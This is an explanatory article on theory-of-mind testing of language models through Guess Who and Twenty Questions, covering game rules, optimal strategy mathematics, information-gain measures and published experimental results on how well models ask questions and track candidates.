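# Theory of mind tests for AI agents in deduction games such as Guess Who and Twenty Questions

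## What are these games, and what is a theory of mind test?

Twenty Questions and Guess Who are deduction games in which one player has an item in mind and another tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. Researchers now have large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, play both games. They want to learn how well the models reason when information is missing, and whether they keep track of what another player knows. Keeping track of this is part of a wider ability that psychologists call theory of mind. The games seem well suited to testing that ability, but this depends largely on whether the model asks or answers the questions and on what the experimenters count as success.

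### The rules

Twenty Questions is a parlour game that people in London were playing by the 1780s. One player, the answerer, thinks of something, and the questioner has twenty yes-or-no questions to identify it. The answerer may not lie. Some versions allow "maybe", and some begin with a hint such as "animal, vegetable or mineral", but there is no written list of possible answers. The questioner can win because each answer can rule out many possibilities. If every question split the remaining possibilities exactly in half, twenty answers could distinguish 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, items.

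In Guess Who, a board game from 1979, the players can see all the possible answers. Each of the two players has a board showing the same 24 named cartoon faces and holds a secret card with one of those faces on it. Under the rules for a smaller travel edition (Hasbro, 2023), a player asks one question about the other's character ("Does your Mystery Character have a hat?"), hears the answer, and closes the doors on the faces it rules out. Then the other player asks. A player who feels sure enough can name a character instead of asking, but a wrong guess immediately loses the game, both in this edition and in Hasbro's full-size *Guess Who?* (2017).

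Guess Who players take turns asking and answering questions, but experimenters often separate these roles. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) built their main experiment on a cooperative form of Battleship, in which a "Captain" asks about hidden ships and a "Spotter" who sees the whole board answers. They then repeated the work with a one-player version of Guess Who. In that version the model only asks questions, and it has no card of its own to protect and no opponent eliminating candidates.

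### The candidate set

Four faces from the original board are enough to show how the deduction runs.

| Character | Hat | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Anita | no | no |
| Claire | yes | yes |
| Maria | yes | no |
| Sam | no | yes |

Say Ben has drawn Sam, and Nora is asking. She starts with four possibilities. She asks whether the character wears a hat, Ben says no, and Claire and Maria drop out. She asks about glasses, Ben says yes, and only Sam is left. The items that are still compatible with every answer so far form the candidate set. If $C_{t-1}$ is the set before question number $t$, and $a_t$ is the answer that comes back, then

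$$C_t = \{\, s \in C_{t-1} : q_t(s) = a_t \,\},$$

where $q_t(s)$ is the answer that would be true if $s$ were the hidden item. Had Nora opened with "Is it Maria?", three times out of four the answer would have been no, and she would still have had three faces to sort through. *GuessArena* (2025), a test of language models modelled on the game, describes the incentive in just these terms: the player who wants to finish in few turns should pick the questions that shrink the candidate set most.

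The formula includes nothing about Ben's mind. On the physical board, the closed doors show which candidates have been ruled out, and a questioner could follow the rule mechanically without thinking about the person opposite. In practice answerers make mistakes, so Grand and colleagues use a softer version, in which an answer lowers the probability of the possibilities that contradict it without eliminating them. Twenty Questions also has a candidate set in principle, but the questioner has to supply its members from memory.

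### Theory of mind and the false-belief test

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute knowledge, beliefs and intentions to others and to use them to predict or influence what they do. The phrase comes from a 1978 article about chimpanzees by David Premack and Guy Woodruff. Surveys of the work on language models, such as *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), usually add emotions and desires to the list. Guessing games depend on what each player knows and have little to do with emotions or desires.

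The best-known test is a short scene with two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for the marble? The right answer is the basket, because Sally did not see the move. A child who answers from their own knowledge rather than Sally's will say the box.

Anne moves the marble so that Sally's belief about where it is will be false. If she left it alone, a child could answer correctly by reporting where the marble is, and the tester would learn nothing about whether the child had considered Sally at all. In the 1985 study that made the test standard, 23 of 27 typically developing children answered correctly, compared with 4 of 20 autistic children. Children generally begin to pass at around age four, according to Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge in *Syntactic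 Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind*.

Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. After Ben answers "no" to Nora's question about the hat, she believes that his character is either Anita or Sam. This is a first-order belief because it is about the world, in this case a card. Ben, if he is paying attention, believes that Nora has narrowed it down to Anita or Sam. This is a second-order belief because it is about another player's belief. To follow Nora's progress, Ben has to keep track of her two candidates and keep them separate from his own knowledge that the answer is Sam.

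Psychology papers do not all number orders of belief the same way. Chen and colleagues count every belief in the chain, so "Where will Sally look for her marble?" is a first-order question and "Where does Anne think Sally will look?" is a second-order one. Arslan and colleagues count only what a thinker attributes to somebody else, so a plain thought about the world is zero-order. Ben's thought about Nora would be first-order theory of mind on their scale, although it is a second-order belief by Chen and colleagues' count.

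Like the child watching Sally, Ben knows the truth and has to represent the view of someone who does not. But Nora is only uninformed, while Sally has a false belief about where the marble is. In an honest game of Guess Who without errors, the questioner never acquires a false belief. Nora would form one only if Ben lied or misread his card. If he mistakenly answered "yes" about the hat, for example, she would be left choosing between Claire and Maria, both of whom are wrong.

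### How a language model plays

A language model receives text and writes a continuation. In a game, the text is the transcript, the visible record of the conversation, which the model rereads from the start before writing each message. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) describes a questioner that receives every earlier question with its answer and uses them to produce either another question or a final guess.

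The prompts printed in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) open with the instructions for Twenty Questions, the category of the hidden item and the maximum number of turns. They then list each earlier question with its answer and a status line that records whether the game is over. The model must then ask exactly one more question. Unless the prompt includes a list of candidates, as one in the paper does, the model has to work out afresh each time which items are still possible, based on the answers so far.

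Many current models also write hidden reasoning, which is text that comes before the reply and that the other player does not see. A questioner can use it, for example, to list the remaining candidates and try out a few questions on them. Researchers can use it as evidence in addition to the moves.

If the experimenters put the secret item in the answering model's instructions, the model rereads it with the rest of the transcript. If they tell the model to choose an item instead, the choice may not be written down anywhere, and a chat model has limited means of remembering what it hasn't written.

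### Why researchers turned to games

The first theory of mind tests for language models were stories modeled on the Sally-Anne test, each followed by a question, often multiple-choice. Models soon did well on them. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, solved 75 percent of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Researchers disagree about whether such scores show that models track beliefs at all.

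One reason for doubt is that models' training data commonly includes the classic tests together with their answers, as critics cited in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) pointed out. A model may have memorised the solution, or it may have learned the pattern that when an object moves while somebody is out of the room, the answer is the old location. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) lists both worries.

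One remedy for memorised answers is to test models on new stories. Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, wrote a program that generates such stories and precisely controls which character witnesses which event. They also asked comparison questions about the state of the story's world, and most of the models they tested answered these more accurately than questions about what a character thinks. However, the model still only reads the story and takes no part in it. Chen and colleagues call benchmarks of this kind passive, and *CoMMET* (2026), itself a story-based benchmark, similarly criticises most earlier benchmarks for asking a single question and allowing no interaction.

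There is some evidence that a better score on story tests, where a model only observes the characters, is a poor guide to how it will do on a joint task. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, applied techniques that raise story-test scores to two older models, GPT-4o and the small Llama-3.1-8B, then had the models work through conversations with simulated users. Plain GPT-4o reached 83.18 percent accuracy on a set of maths, physics and moral problems, and its best modified version reached 83.43 percent. All four modified versions of Llama scored slightly below the original. The techniques did help GPT-4o in conversations that called for emotional support.

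In a game, the model takes part in the situation, and a well-designed game makes the right move depend on what the other player knows. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses a word-matching game of this kind. Two models each receive a profession and the same four words, and they must pick the same word without communicating. One word suits the first player's profession, one suits the second's, one is loosely connected with both, and one is a common word unrelated to either. The game has two conditions, which differ only in what the players know. When each player knows the other's profession, it makes sense for both to pick the word connected with both professions. When only the first player knows both professions, it makes more sense to pick the word that suits the second player's, because the second player doesn't know the first's. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model,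 coordinated as expected nearly every time in both conditions. Most of the other 13 models did so in only 20 to 30 percent of the games in the one-sided condition, mostly because the informed player chose a word that the uninformed player had no reason to choose.

Guess Who and Twenty Questions have no such switch built in. Their advantage is that each game unfolds differently, so a model cannot simply recite a remembered answer, even though the rules and plenty of sample games are surely in its training data. But a model can win in more than one way, and the experiments test three different abilities.

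The questioner, Nora, has to track her own uncertainty. She needs to know which faces are left and find a question that divides them well. Her beliefs about the card are first-order beliefs, and if Ben answers honestly, she can play perfectly without considering what he is thinking.

The answerer has to keep a secret. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (2026) notes that many activities require this, from Hangman to a negotiation in which the buyer has a private limit. Experimenters usually test it by checking whether the answers are consistent. In the Twenty Questions task of *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), the model picks a secret word from a fixed list and a simulated user questions it, sometimes about things that earlier answers have already settled. The model loses if it contradicts itself once. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes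 a model that agrees its object is heavier than an elephant and later agrees it is lighter than a cat. An answerer that is always consistent may still have no idea how close the questioner is to the solution.

Ben is tracking the other player's knowledge when he keeps in mind that Nora is down to Anita and Sam. This ability requires a second-order belief, and of the three abilities it is the one that the phrase "theory of mind" most plainly describes. Experiments with these games seldom measure it directly. Most score the questions a model asks, or check whether the secret it is supposed to keep stays the same.

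## Which moves require knowing what the other player knows?

Most moves in Guess Who and Twenty Questions do not require knowing what the other player knows. A questioner who faces a truthful answerer can play perfectly from her own candidate set, and an answerer can usually reply correctly by checking a fact about the secret. The other player's knowledge matters when a question refers back to earlier turns, when the answerer may be ignorant or mistaken, when someone chooses a secret because it will be hard to find, or when two players race each other.

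### What each role needs

Any question Nora could ask divides her candidate set into items that would get a "yes" and items that would get a "no", and she can judge how useful the question is from the sizes of the two parts. If Ben answers truthfully, she needs no other information to choose a question.

Grand and colleagues improved how two models played one-player Guess Who, using a method that represents the answerer only as a fixed chance that an answer is wrong. A helper program keeps a weighted sample of the possible characters and uses it to choose the most informative of several questions that the model proposes. The program also picks the guess that the sample makes most likely. Both models found the hidden character far more often with this help.

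Ben's job is even simpler. When Nora asks whether his character wears a hat, he needs to understand the question and look at the card. The right answer is the same on the first turn as on the tenth, however close Nora is to winning. In Twenty Questions he also needs some general knowledge, such as whether an otter is a mammal, and if he chose the item himself, he has to stick to it.

Formal versions of the game often explicitly assume that the correct answer to a question doesn't depend on when it is asked. In *Game of Thought*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) treat Twenty Questions as a contest between an "Item Chooser" and a questioner, and assume that each question has a single correct answer for each item, whatever the players have said before. In the notation used earlier, the answer $q_t(s)$ depends only on the item $s$.

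### Questions that refer back to earlier turns

Real players sometimes ask questions that depend on which faces they have already ruled out. Suppose Nora has narrowed Ben's card down to Anita and Sam, and she asks, "Of the faces I have left, is yours the only one with glasses?" Ben's card is Sam, and Anita doesn't wear glasses, so the right answer is yes. If Ben looks at all four faces instead, he will wrongly say no, because Claire wears glasses too.

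The correct answer now depends on both the item and Nora's candidate set, so it should be written $q_t(s, C_{t-1})$. The question resembles a small Sally-Anne test, because an answerer who ignores the difference between his view and Nora's will give the wrong answer.

Questions that depend on earlier moves or conversation came up often enough in the human Battleship games that Grand and colleagues sorted the questions into two groups. Questions in one group can be answered from the true board alone. Those in the other also require the history of the game, such as "Is it longer than 3 tiles?" and "Should I keep firing up?" To answer the question about length, the Spotter has to work out which ship "it" is, which is usually clear from the earlier conversation. The question about firing requires more, because the Spotter has to consider what the Captain has already hit and is trying to do next.

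### Answerers who don't know, or get it wrong

So far Ben has known every answer. In *GameArena* (2024), a set of live games between people and models, a human thinks of an object and the model asks questions to identify it. The model's instructions list five acceptable replies: yes, no, probably yes, probably no and don't know. A questioner who may hear "don't know" has a reason to consider what the other person knows before choosing a question.

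Choosing the best question can require the questioner to estimate what the answerer knows about the subject. Suppose eight candidates remain. One question would split them four and four, but the answerer has only a 50% chance of knowing the answer. Another would split them two and six, and anybody could answer it. The first question leaves four candidates if the answerer knows and eight if not, which averages six, assuming the answerer's ignorance doesn't depend on which item it is. The second leaves two candidates a quarter of the time and six the rest of the time, which averages five. The second question is therefore better, but a questioner who considered only the candidate set would choose the first.

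Allowing for occasional mistakes requires knowing less about the other player. To model a Spotter who sometimes errs, Grand and colleagues set the chance of a wrong answer at 10 percent and use it to reweight the possibilities. With the four faces, a "no" to the question about the hat would leave Anita and Sam at 45 percent each, and Claire and Maria at 5 percent each. This keeps Nora from eliminating the right face because of one mistake, but it treats Ben's errors as random. She would need to think about his beliefs if his mistakes followed a pattern. For example, if she knows that he counts a headband as a hat, she can predict which of his answers will mislead her.

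Grand and colleagues suggest estimating each Spotter's reliability during play instead of fixing it in advance, since people are very sensitive to how far they can trust a source. That would be a step towards modelling the other player, though a reliability score doesn't explain why a Spotter is wrong.

### Choosing a secret that is hard to find

An answerer who can choose the secret can try to make it hard to find, and it helps to know what the questioner is likely to ask. Cui and colleagues illustrate this with three items, "Oppenheimer", "Alan Turing" and "A Beautiful Mind", and three questions.

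| Item | Related to codes? | Is it a movie? | Is it a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | no | yes | yes |
| Alan Turing | yes | no | yes |
| A Beautiful Mind | yes | yes | no |

Each question gets a "no" for exactly one item, so a "no" ends the game and a "yes" leaves two items. If the questioner always opens with the question about codes, a chooser who knows this will avoid "Oppenheimer", and the game will always take two questions. If the questioner instead picks the opening question at random, the game has a one-in-three chance of ending after one question, whatever the secret is, and the average falls to $\tfrac13 \cdot 1 + \tfrac23 \cdot 2 = \tfrac53$ questions.

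If the questioner cannot open with "Is it a person?", the chooser can pick "A Beautiful Mind". Neither of the other two openings can identify it in one question, even if the questioner randomises between them.

The chooser's advantage disappears if the questioner can ask about any group of items. Cui and colleagues prove that with $2^k$ items and no limits on the questions, halving the set each time finds every item in exactly $k$ questions. No secret is then harder than another. A secret is hard only relative to the questions a particular questioner can ask or is likely to think of. In Twenty Questions, the questioner has to invent the questions, so choosing a good secret involves some guessing about which ones the other player will think of.

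### The race in two-player Guess Who

In ordinary Guess Who, Nora and Ben both ask and answer questions, and the first to identify the other's character wins. So Nora has a reason to care how much Ben knows, even if every question is self-contained and every answer is true.

Let $W(n,m)$ be the probability that the player about to move wins when that player has $n$ candidates left, the opponent has $m$, and both play optimally. This assumes that all remaining candidates are equally likely, the players answer truthfully, and the mover can split the candidates in any way. Such splits are possible in the real game. O'Neill (2021) points out in *Optimal guessing in 'Guess Who'* that a player can always list names ("Are you Max or Claire or Anne?") or ask whether the character's name comes before a given word in the alphabet.

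Naming a character uses the turn. A correct name wins, and a wrong one only removes that character, so the player has to wait until the next turn to guess again. Hasbro used this rule in a 2013 edition.

A player with one candidate left simply names it, so

$$W(1,m) = 1.$$

With two or more candidates the mover has two kinds of move. Naming a character wins immediately with probability $1/n$. Otherwise the mover has $n-1$ candidates left and the opponent becomes the mover, so the chance of winning from there is one minus the opponent's chance:

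$$N(n,m) = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\bigl[1 - W(m,\,n-1)\bigr].$$

Asking about a group of $k$ characters cannot win on the spot, but it leaves either $k$ or $n-k$ candidates:

$$S_k(n,m) = \frac{k}{n}\,\bigl[1 - W(m,k)\bigr] + \frac{n-k}{n}\,\bigl[1 - W(m,\,n-k)\bigr].$$

The value $W(n,m)$ is the largest of these numbers, with $k$ running from 2 to $n-1$. A question about a single character is never better than naming that character. Each value depends only on positions with fewer candidates, so anyone can compute the values by hand, starting from the base case.

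Say Nora has eight candidates left and Ben has two. If she asks a question that splits hers evenly, she will have four. Ben then names one of his two and is right half the time. If he is wrong, he has only one left and will win on his next turn, so Nora has to name one of her four immediately. Her chance of winning is $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14 = \tfrac18$.

If she names a character straight away, she wins with probability $\tfrac18$. If she is wrong and Ben misses too, she can guess again from the remaining seven, which adds $\tfrac78 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac17 = \tfrac1{16}$. Her total chance of winning is therefore $\tfrac3{16}$, which is 1.5 times the $\tfrac18$ she gets from asking a question that splits the characters evenly. Every other split also gives her $\tfrac18$.

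Suppose Ben has four candidates and Nora still has eight. If she halves her set, both players have four and it is Ben's turn. One of his best replies is to halve his own set, which leaves Nora to move with four candidates against two. She should then name one, and her chance of winning is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac16 = \tfrac38$. If she instead names one of her eight at the start, her chance is $\tfrac18 + \tfrac78\,[1 - W(4,7)] = \tfrac5{16}$, since $W(4,7) = \tfrac{11}{14}$.

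The same recursion gives Nora's chances against other opponents. The table uses sixteenths to make them easy to compare.

| Ben's candidates | Nora names one of her eight | Nora splits them evenly | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/16 | 0 | name |
| 2 | 3/16 | 2/16 | name |
| 3 | 4/16 | 4/16 | equal |
| 4 | 5/16 | 6/16 | split |
| 8 | 8/16 | 10/16 | split |

Nora has the same eight faces and the same questions to choose from in every row, but her best move changes with what Ben knows. O'Neill proves that in this version of the game, a player can always play perfectly by halving their own candidates until the opponent has one or two left, and then naming one candidate each turn.

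### What happens under other rules

The earlier paper *Optimal Strategy in "Guess Who?"* (Nica, 2015) also concludes that the player who is behind should take bold risks, and that the right risk depends on how many candidates the opponent has. It uses a faster rule, in which a player wins as soon as only one candidate is left, without having to name it. With eight candidates against two, asking about one character wins one time in eight, and an even split always loses because the opponent is certain to finish on the next turn. With eight against four, asking about two characters is best and wins with probability $\tfrac5{16}$, compared with $\tfrac14$ for either an even split or asking about one character. The numbers therefore differ from those in the table, and so does the best move against four.

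The rule on wrong guesses matters more. *Optimal play in 'Guess Who?'* (Cushing, Gipp and colleagues, 2025) analyses the official rules, under which a wrong guess loses the game. The full-size edition that Hasbro published in 2017 has the same rule. With eight candidates left against the opponent's two, the best move is then an even split, which wins a quarter of the time, rather than a guess, which wins an eighth of the time. This reverses the result in the table.

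This is because Ben, with two candidates left, can no longer guess without a one-half chance of losing immediately. It is safer for him to ask a question that distinguishes the two and name the character on his next turn. That gives Nora an extra turn, which she can use to guess from four candidates instead of eight.

Cushing and colleagues find that under these rules, splitting the candidates as evenly as possible is nearly always best, however many candidates the opponent has left. Apart from a few small positions, the exception is when the opponent has one candidate left. The opponent will then win on the next turn, so the player to move has to guess now.

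How well Guess Who tests whether a model tracks its opponent's knowledge depends on the penalty for a wrong guess. If a wrong guess loses the game, a model can ignore its opponent and keep asking questions that halve the remaining candidates until almost the end. The number of candidates the opponent has left changes the best move in a wider range of positions when a wrong guess forfeits only a turn.

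### Bookkeeping or mind-reading?

An obvious objection to calling any of this theory of mind is that a model could name a character at the right moment through accurate bookkeeping alone. Ben's count follows from the questions he has asked and the answers Nora has given him, so a spreadsheet could keep it. Nica treats both players' progress as public, and O'Neill notes that each player can use the series of questions to work out the state of the other's board, apart from one detail.

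But in this game, tracking what someone knows consists of that kind of bookkeeping. Nora has to combine each of Ben's questions with her own answer to work out which faces he can now rule out, keep the result separate from her own candidate set, and use it to choose a move. The Sally-Anne test, the standard test of theory of mind, requires something similar, since a record of who was in the room when the marble moved is enough to solve it. If tasks didn't count as theory of mind when visible events determined the answer, the Sally-Anne test wouldn't count either.

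The objection has some force when the evidence is a single good move. The formula needs only the number $m$, and a model could keep a rough tally of Ben's progress without representing what he believes. It could know that he has two faces left without knowing that they are Anita and Sam. To test whether it knows which faces remain, an experimenter would have to ask for the names.

O'Neill specifies that the two players hold different characters, so each can rule out the one on their own card and knows slightly more than the public record of questions and answers shows. Suppose Nora holds Anita, Ben holds Sam, and Ben asks whether Nora's character has a hat. Nora says no, which leaves Anita and Sam as the only candidates on the public record. Ben already knows it is Anita because he holds Sam himself.

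Nora cannot see Ben's card. If she has learned nothing about it yet, she should assign a one-in-three chance that he holds Sam and is ready to win, and a two-in-three chance that he has two candidates left. Her estimate of what Ben knows therefore depends on how uncertain she is about his card. The published solutions ignore this and treat both players' candidate counts as known. On a board of 24 faces, this simplification changes the count by at most one, but that difference matters when the opponent is nearly finished.

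### What the published versions ask of a model

Researchers have mostly given models versions of these games that leave out the race. *TextArena* (Guertler, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an open collection of text games for testing and training language models, is a prominent example. It tags each game with up to five of ten skills. Twenty Questions is tagged with theory of mind, logical reasoning and uncertainty estimation, and Guess Who with those three plus memory recall and adaptability.

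Guess Who and Twenty Questions are both one-player games in this collection, which uses the same version of Guess Who as Grand and colleagues. They are the only two of its 16 one-player games that have the theory of mind label. Mastermind and Wordle don't have it, although they also involve a lone player deducing something hidden from truthful feedback. The two-player version of Battleship doesn't have it either.

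If the answers are truthful and the questions self-contained, a player in TextArena's versions of Guess Who and Twenty Questions only needs to track a set of candidates, as in Mastermind. The designers probably tagged these games with theory of mind because they look like conversations and people play them together at home. The tag matters because Guertler and colleagues estimate a model's ability in each skill from a weighted average of its results in the games tagged with that skill, so a model that became better at dividing lists of characters would get credit for theory of mind.

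In a better test, two models would play the full game, and each would be asked during play what the other knows. A narrow literature search found no study that does this, though one may exist. In the experiments it did find, one side asked questions and the other answered.

Related work uses parts of this design. In the Twenty Questions task of *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), the questioner states its best guess after every turn, outside the conversation, and a second model checks whether it is right. These guesses track what the questioner believes about the item. The questioner could also be asked about its opponent's beliefs, but the task doesn't include that question. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* aims to test theory of mind through interactive play, but uses a different game.

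In Guess Who, an experimenter could give the model the same eight candidates twice, once against an opponent with four left and once against an opponent with two, and leave it to work out the opponent's count from the transcript. If a wrong guess only loses a turn, the model should ask a question that splits its candidates in half in the first case and name a character in the second. Scoring these moves would be quicker than comparing win rates, because naming a character when the opponent has two left raises the chance of winning only from 12.5 to 18.75 percent, and detecting that difference reliably would take hundreds of games. The experimenter could then ask the model which characters its opponent still considers possible, to check whether a correct move came with a correct account of what the opponent knew.

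## How well do models ask questions when the candidates are listed?

When given a list of candidates, recent models usually ask nearly optimal questions. Somewhat older models also asked reasonable questions but lost many games because they failed to combine the answers. A fixed list lets experimenters distinguish poor questions from failures to combine answers, because they can compute what each answer rules out and compare it with what the model does next.

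### Expected information gain

Researchers measure a questioner's uncertainty in bits. If $N$ candidates are equally likely, the uncertainty is $\log_2 N$ bits, so each halving of the candidates removes one bit. Nora has 3 bits of uncertainty with eight faces left and 2 bits with four.

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of her candidates would get a truthful "yes". With probability $p$ she hears "yes", keeps that fraction, and sheds $\log_2 \frac{1}{p}$ bits of uncertainty. With probability $1-p$ she hears "no" and sheds $\log_2 \frac{1}{1-p}$ bits. The average of the two is the binary entropy of $p$:

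$$H(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

A question's expected information gain is 1 bit when it splits the candidates evenly and 0.81 bits when a quarter of them would get a "yes". It is zero when Nora already knows the answer. Naming one character out of 100 gains only 0.08 bits on average.

Now let Ben give the wrong answer with probability $e$, whatever the question. Nora hears "yes" if the true answer is yes and he gets it right, or if the true answer is no and he gets it wrong. The probability of hearing "yes" is therefore

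$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = e + (1-2e)p,$$

and her uncertainty about the reply is the binary entropy of that number. Some of this uncertainty has nothing to do with the character. Even if she knew whose face was on the card, she would still have $H(e)$ bits of uncertainty about whether Ben would slip. Subtracting that part leaves the expected information gain:

$$\mathrm{EIG} = H\bigl(e + (1-2e)p\bigr) - H(e).$$

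The subtraction is valid because, on average, learning the reply reduces uncertainty about the character by exactly as much as learning the character would reduce uncertainty about the reply.

Grand and colleagues assume a 10 percent error rate, which makes $H(e)$ 0.469 bits. An even split gains the most possible, $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits. If the correct answer is "yes" for a quarter of the candidates, Nora hears "yes" with probability $0.1 + 0.8 \cdot 0.25 = 0.3$, and the gain is $0.881 - 0.469$, or about 0.41 bits.

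Experimenters calculate $p$ from the candidates that remain when every answer is applied correctly, which may differ from the candidates the model believes remain. A model that has lost track might ask an excellent question about the wrong set and score close to zero. In *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024) say their calculation assumes that the model can rule out excluded candidates, which they acknowledge may be a strong assumption for a language model.

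### Guess Who with 100 characters

The standard TextArena version of Guess Who has 24 characters and allows 40 questions, so a model could win by asking about every character by name. To prevent this, Grand and colleagues had GPT-5, a reasoning model from OpenAI, invent 76 more characters, checked that all 100 could be told apart, and cut the limit to eight questions. The model playing the game then had one guess and lost if it was wrong.

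Identifying one of 100 characters takes $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits. Seven questions that each split the set nearly in half are enough if the answers are reliable, since the set can shrink from 100 to 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1. The eighth question leaves a little room for uneven splits.

GPT-4o and Llama-4-Scout, a small model from Meta, asked the questions, and GPT-5 answered them. Before every move, the questioner received the full list of characters, with traits such as hair colour, nose shape and clothing style, along with all earlier questions and answers. Characters who had been ruled out stayed on the list, so the questioner had to work out who was still possible. Each questioner played 60 games without help and 60 with each form of help described below.

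To improve the questions, the experimenters asked the model for several at once. A language model then marked which characters would get a "yes" to each question. A program used these marks to compute $p$ and the expected information gain, then asked GPT-5 the highest-scoring question. After each answer, the program reweighted the characters, again allowing for a 10 percent chance of error, and used the new weights to score the next questions.

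To improve the guess, the experimenters let the model ask the questions and kept the same running weights. After the eighth answer, the program, instead of the model, guessed the character with the largest weight.

| Questioner | Help | Games won | Bits per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | none | 30.0% | 0.413 |
| Llama-4-Scout | better questions | 45.0% | 0.478 |
| Llama-4-Scout | computed guess | 55.0% | 0.436 |
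| Llama-4-Scout | both | 72.4% | 0.478 |
| GPT-4o | none | 61.7% | 0.454 |
| GPT-4o | better questions | 72.9% | 0.512 |
| GPT-4o | computed guess | 66.7% | 0.455 |
| GPT-4o | both | 90.0% | 0.506 |

Picking a character at random would win 1 percent of the time, so even Llama-4-Scout was using the answers it received to some extent. The bits in the table assume that one answer in ten is wrong. At that rate, all eight answers would be right in only 43 percent of games, and eight questions leave almost no room to recover from a mistake, so GPT-4o could not have won 90 percent of the time. GPT-5's answers must have been much more reliable than the table assumes.

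### Asking well and using the answers

Computing the guess outside the model raised Llama-4-Scout's win rate from 30 to 55 percent, even though the model still chose its own questions. This help would not benefit a player who already drew every available conclusion from the answers, so in many of the games Llama-4-Scout lost, the answers must have pointed to the right character but the model named another.

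With the same help alone, GPT-4o won only three more games out of 60, which could easily be chance. The help made a larger difference once the questions were better, raising the win rate from 72.9 to 90.0 percent. Grand and colleagues conclude that neither model made the best use of all the earlier answers when guessing or reliably found the best question.

Llama-4-Scout asked fairly good questions without help. They averaged 0.413 bits, about what a question provides when a quarter of the candidates would get a "yes". With reliable answers, eight such questions would yield roughly 6.5 bits, nearly the 6.64 needed to identify one character. The model was weaker at deduction than at asking questions. The program helped by applying one question at a time to all 100 characters and storing the result, as Nora does by closing doors on her board.

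Redundant questions are another sign of poor tracking, because the player could already have deduced the answer. A question is redundant if every remaining candidate would get the same answer, so its expected information gain is zero. In Guess Who, only 0.6 percent of Llama-4-Scout's unaided questions were redundant, and none of GPT-4o's were. Redundant questions may have been rare partly because the prompt told the models to ask something different from what they had asked before, and because the characters had so many traits to ask about.

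GPT-5 never played as the questioner in this experiment, because of the cost. Its results in the Battleship game suggest it would have needed much less help.

### The questioner in Collaborative Battleship

In Grand and colleagues' main experiment, four ships of different colours are hidden on an eight-by-eight grid. On each turn, the Captain either asks a yes-or-no question or fires a shot, up to a limit of 15 questions and 40 shots. Forty-two people played the game in pairs, taking turns as Captain and Spotter. The models played as Captain on the same 18 boards, three times each, with GPT-5 as the Spotter.

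The targeting score in the table is the F1 score, which combines the share of shots that hit a ship with the share of ship tiles found. The last row shows a program that asks no questions and always fires at the tile most likely to contain a ship.

| Captain | Questions per game | Bits per question | Redundant questions | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.2 | 0.351 | 2.8% | 0.615 |
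| Llama-4-Scout | 14.9 | 0.242 | 18.5% | 0.367 |
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 0.296 | 14.6% | 0.450 |
| GPT-5 | 8.0 | 0.470 | 0.2% | 0.716 |
| Program without questions | 0 | – | – | 0.614 |

(The caption to these results in the paper gives the error rate as 1.0. That must be a slip for 0.1, since it also gives the ceiling as 0.531 bits, and an error rate of 1.0 would put the ceiling at 1 bit.)

GPT-5 asked roughly as many questions as the people did, and its questions were more informative. The two weaker models used nearly all of their 15 questions, and many of those could already be answered from the visible board or earlier answers. For example, Llama-4-Scout asked whether there was a ship in row A when the answer could give it no new information.

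The program that asked no questions scored as well as the people and much better than GPT-4o with its 14 questions. This suggests that a lack of information was not the weaker models' main problem. When Grand and colleagues selected the most informative of several proposed questions, Llama-4-Scout's average rose from 0.242 to 0.469 bits, almost exactly GPT-5's level, but its targeting score rose only from 0.367 to 0.393. Keeping the original questions but computing the shots from the tracked possibilities raised the score to 0.685. GPT-4o showed the same pattern, reaching 0.471 with better questions and 0.727 with computed shots.

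GPT-5's score barely changed with either kind of help, or with both. Grand and colleagues suggest that it may already have been using effective versions of these strategies internally. That explanation fits the scores, but the scores don't reveal how the model chose its moves.

### Who keeps track of the remaining candidates?

Smaller models had already shown weak tracking. Mazzaccara and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, lists of eight items drawn from two categories. Identifying one of eight items takes 3 bits of information. In the games it won, the model averaged 7.1 questions and gained 0.34 bits per question. Its first question was usually a good one that separated the two categories. But if the answer was "no", the next question tended to be poor, as though the model had not inferred that the item must belong to the other category.

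They then trained the model on 55,000 pairs of questions, in which one question split the remaining candidates evenly and the other was less informative. On new items from familiar categories, its success rate rose from 56.7 to 68.9 percent, and its winning games shortened to an average of 5.2 questions. After a "no", the trained model more often asked about the remaining category. It also named single items more often, which is not a fault late in a game, because naming one of two remaining candidates splits them evenly.

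Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?*, tested whether models improve with practice. The models had to find a hidden word from a fixed set of 157, using a strategy they had written for themselves after five earlier games. Their scores, which depended on how early they found the word, rose by only 4 to 6 percent (GPT-4o went from 0.242 to 0.256). But they had little room to improve, since under the usual formula for this score, a player who halved the set perfectly and named the word on the eighth or ninth turn would get about 0.31.

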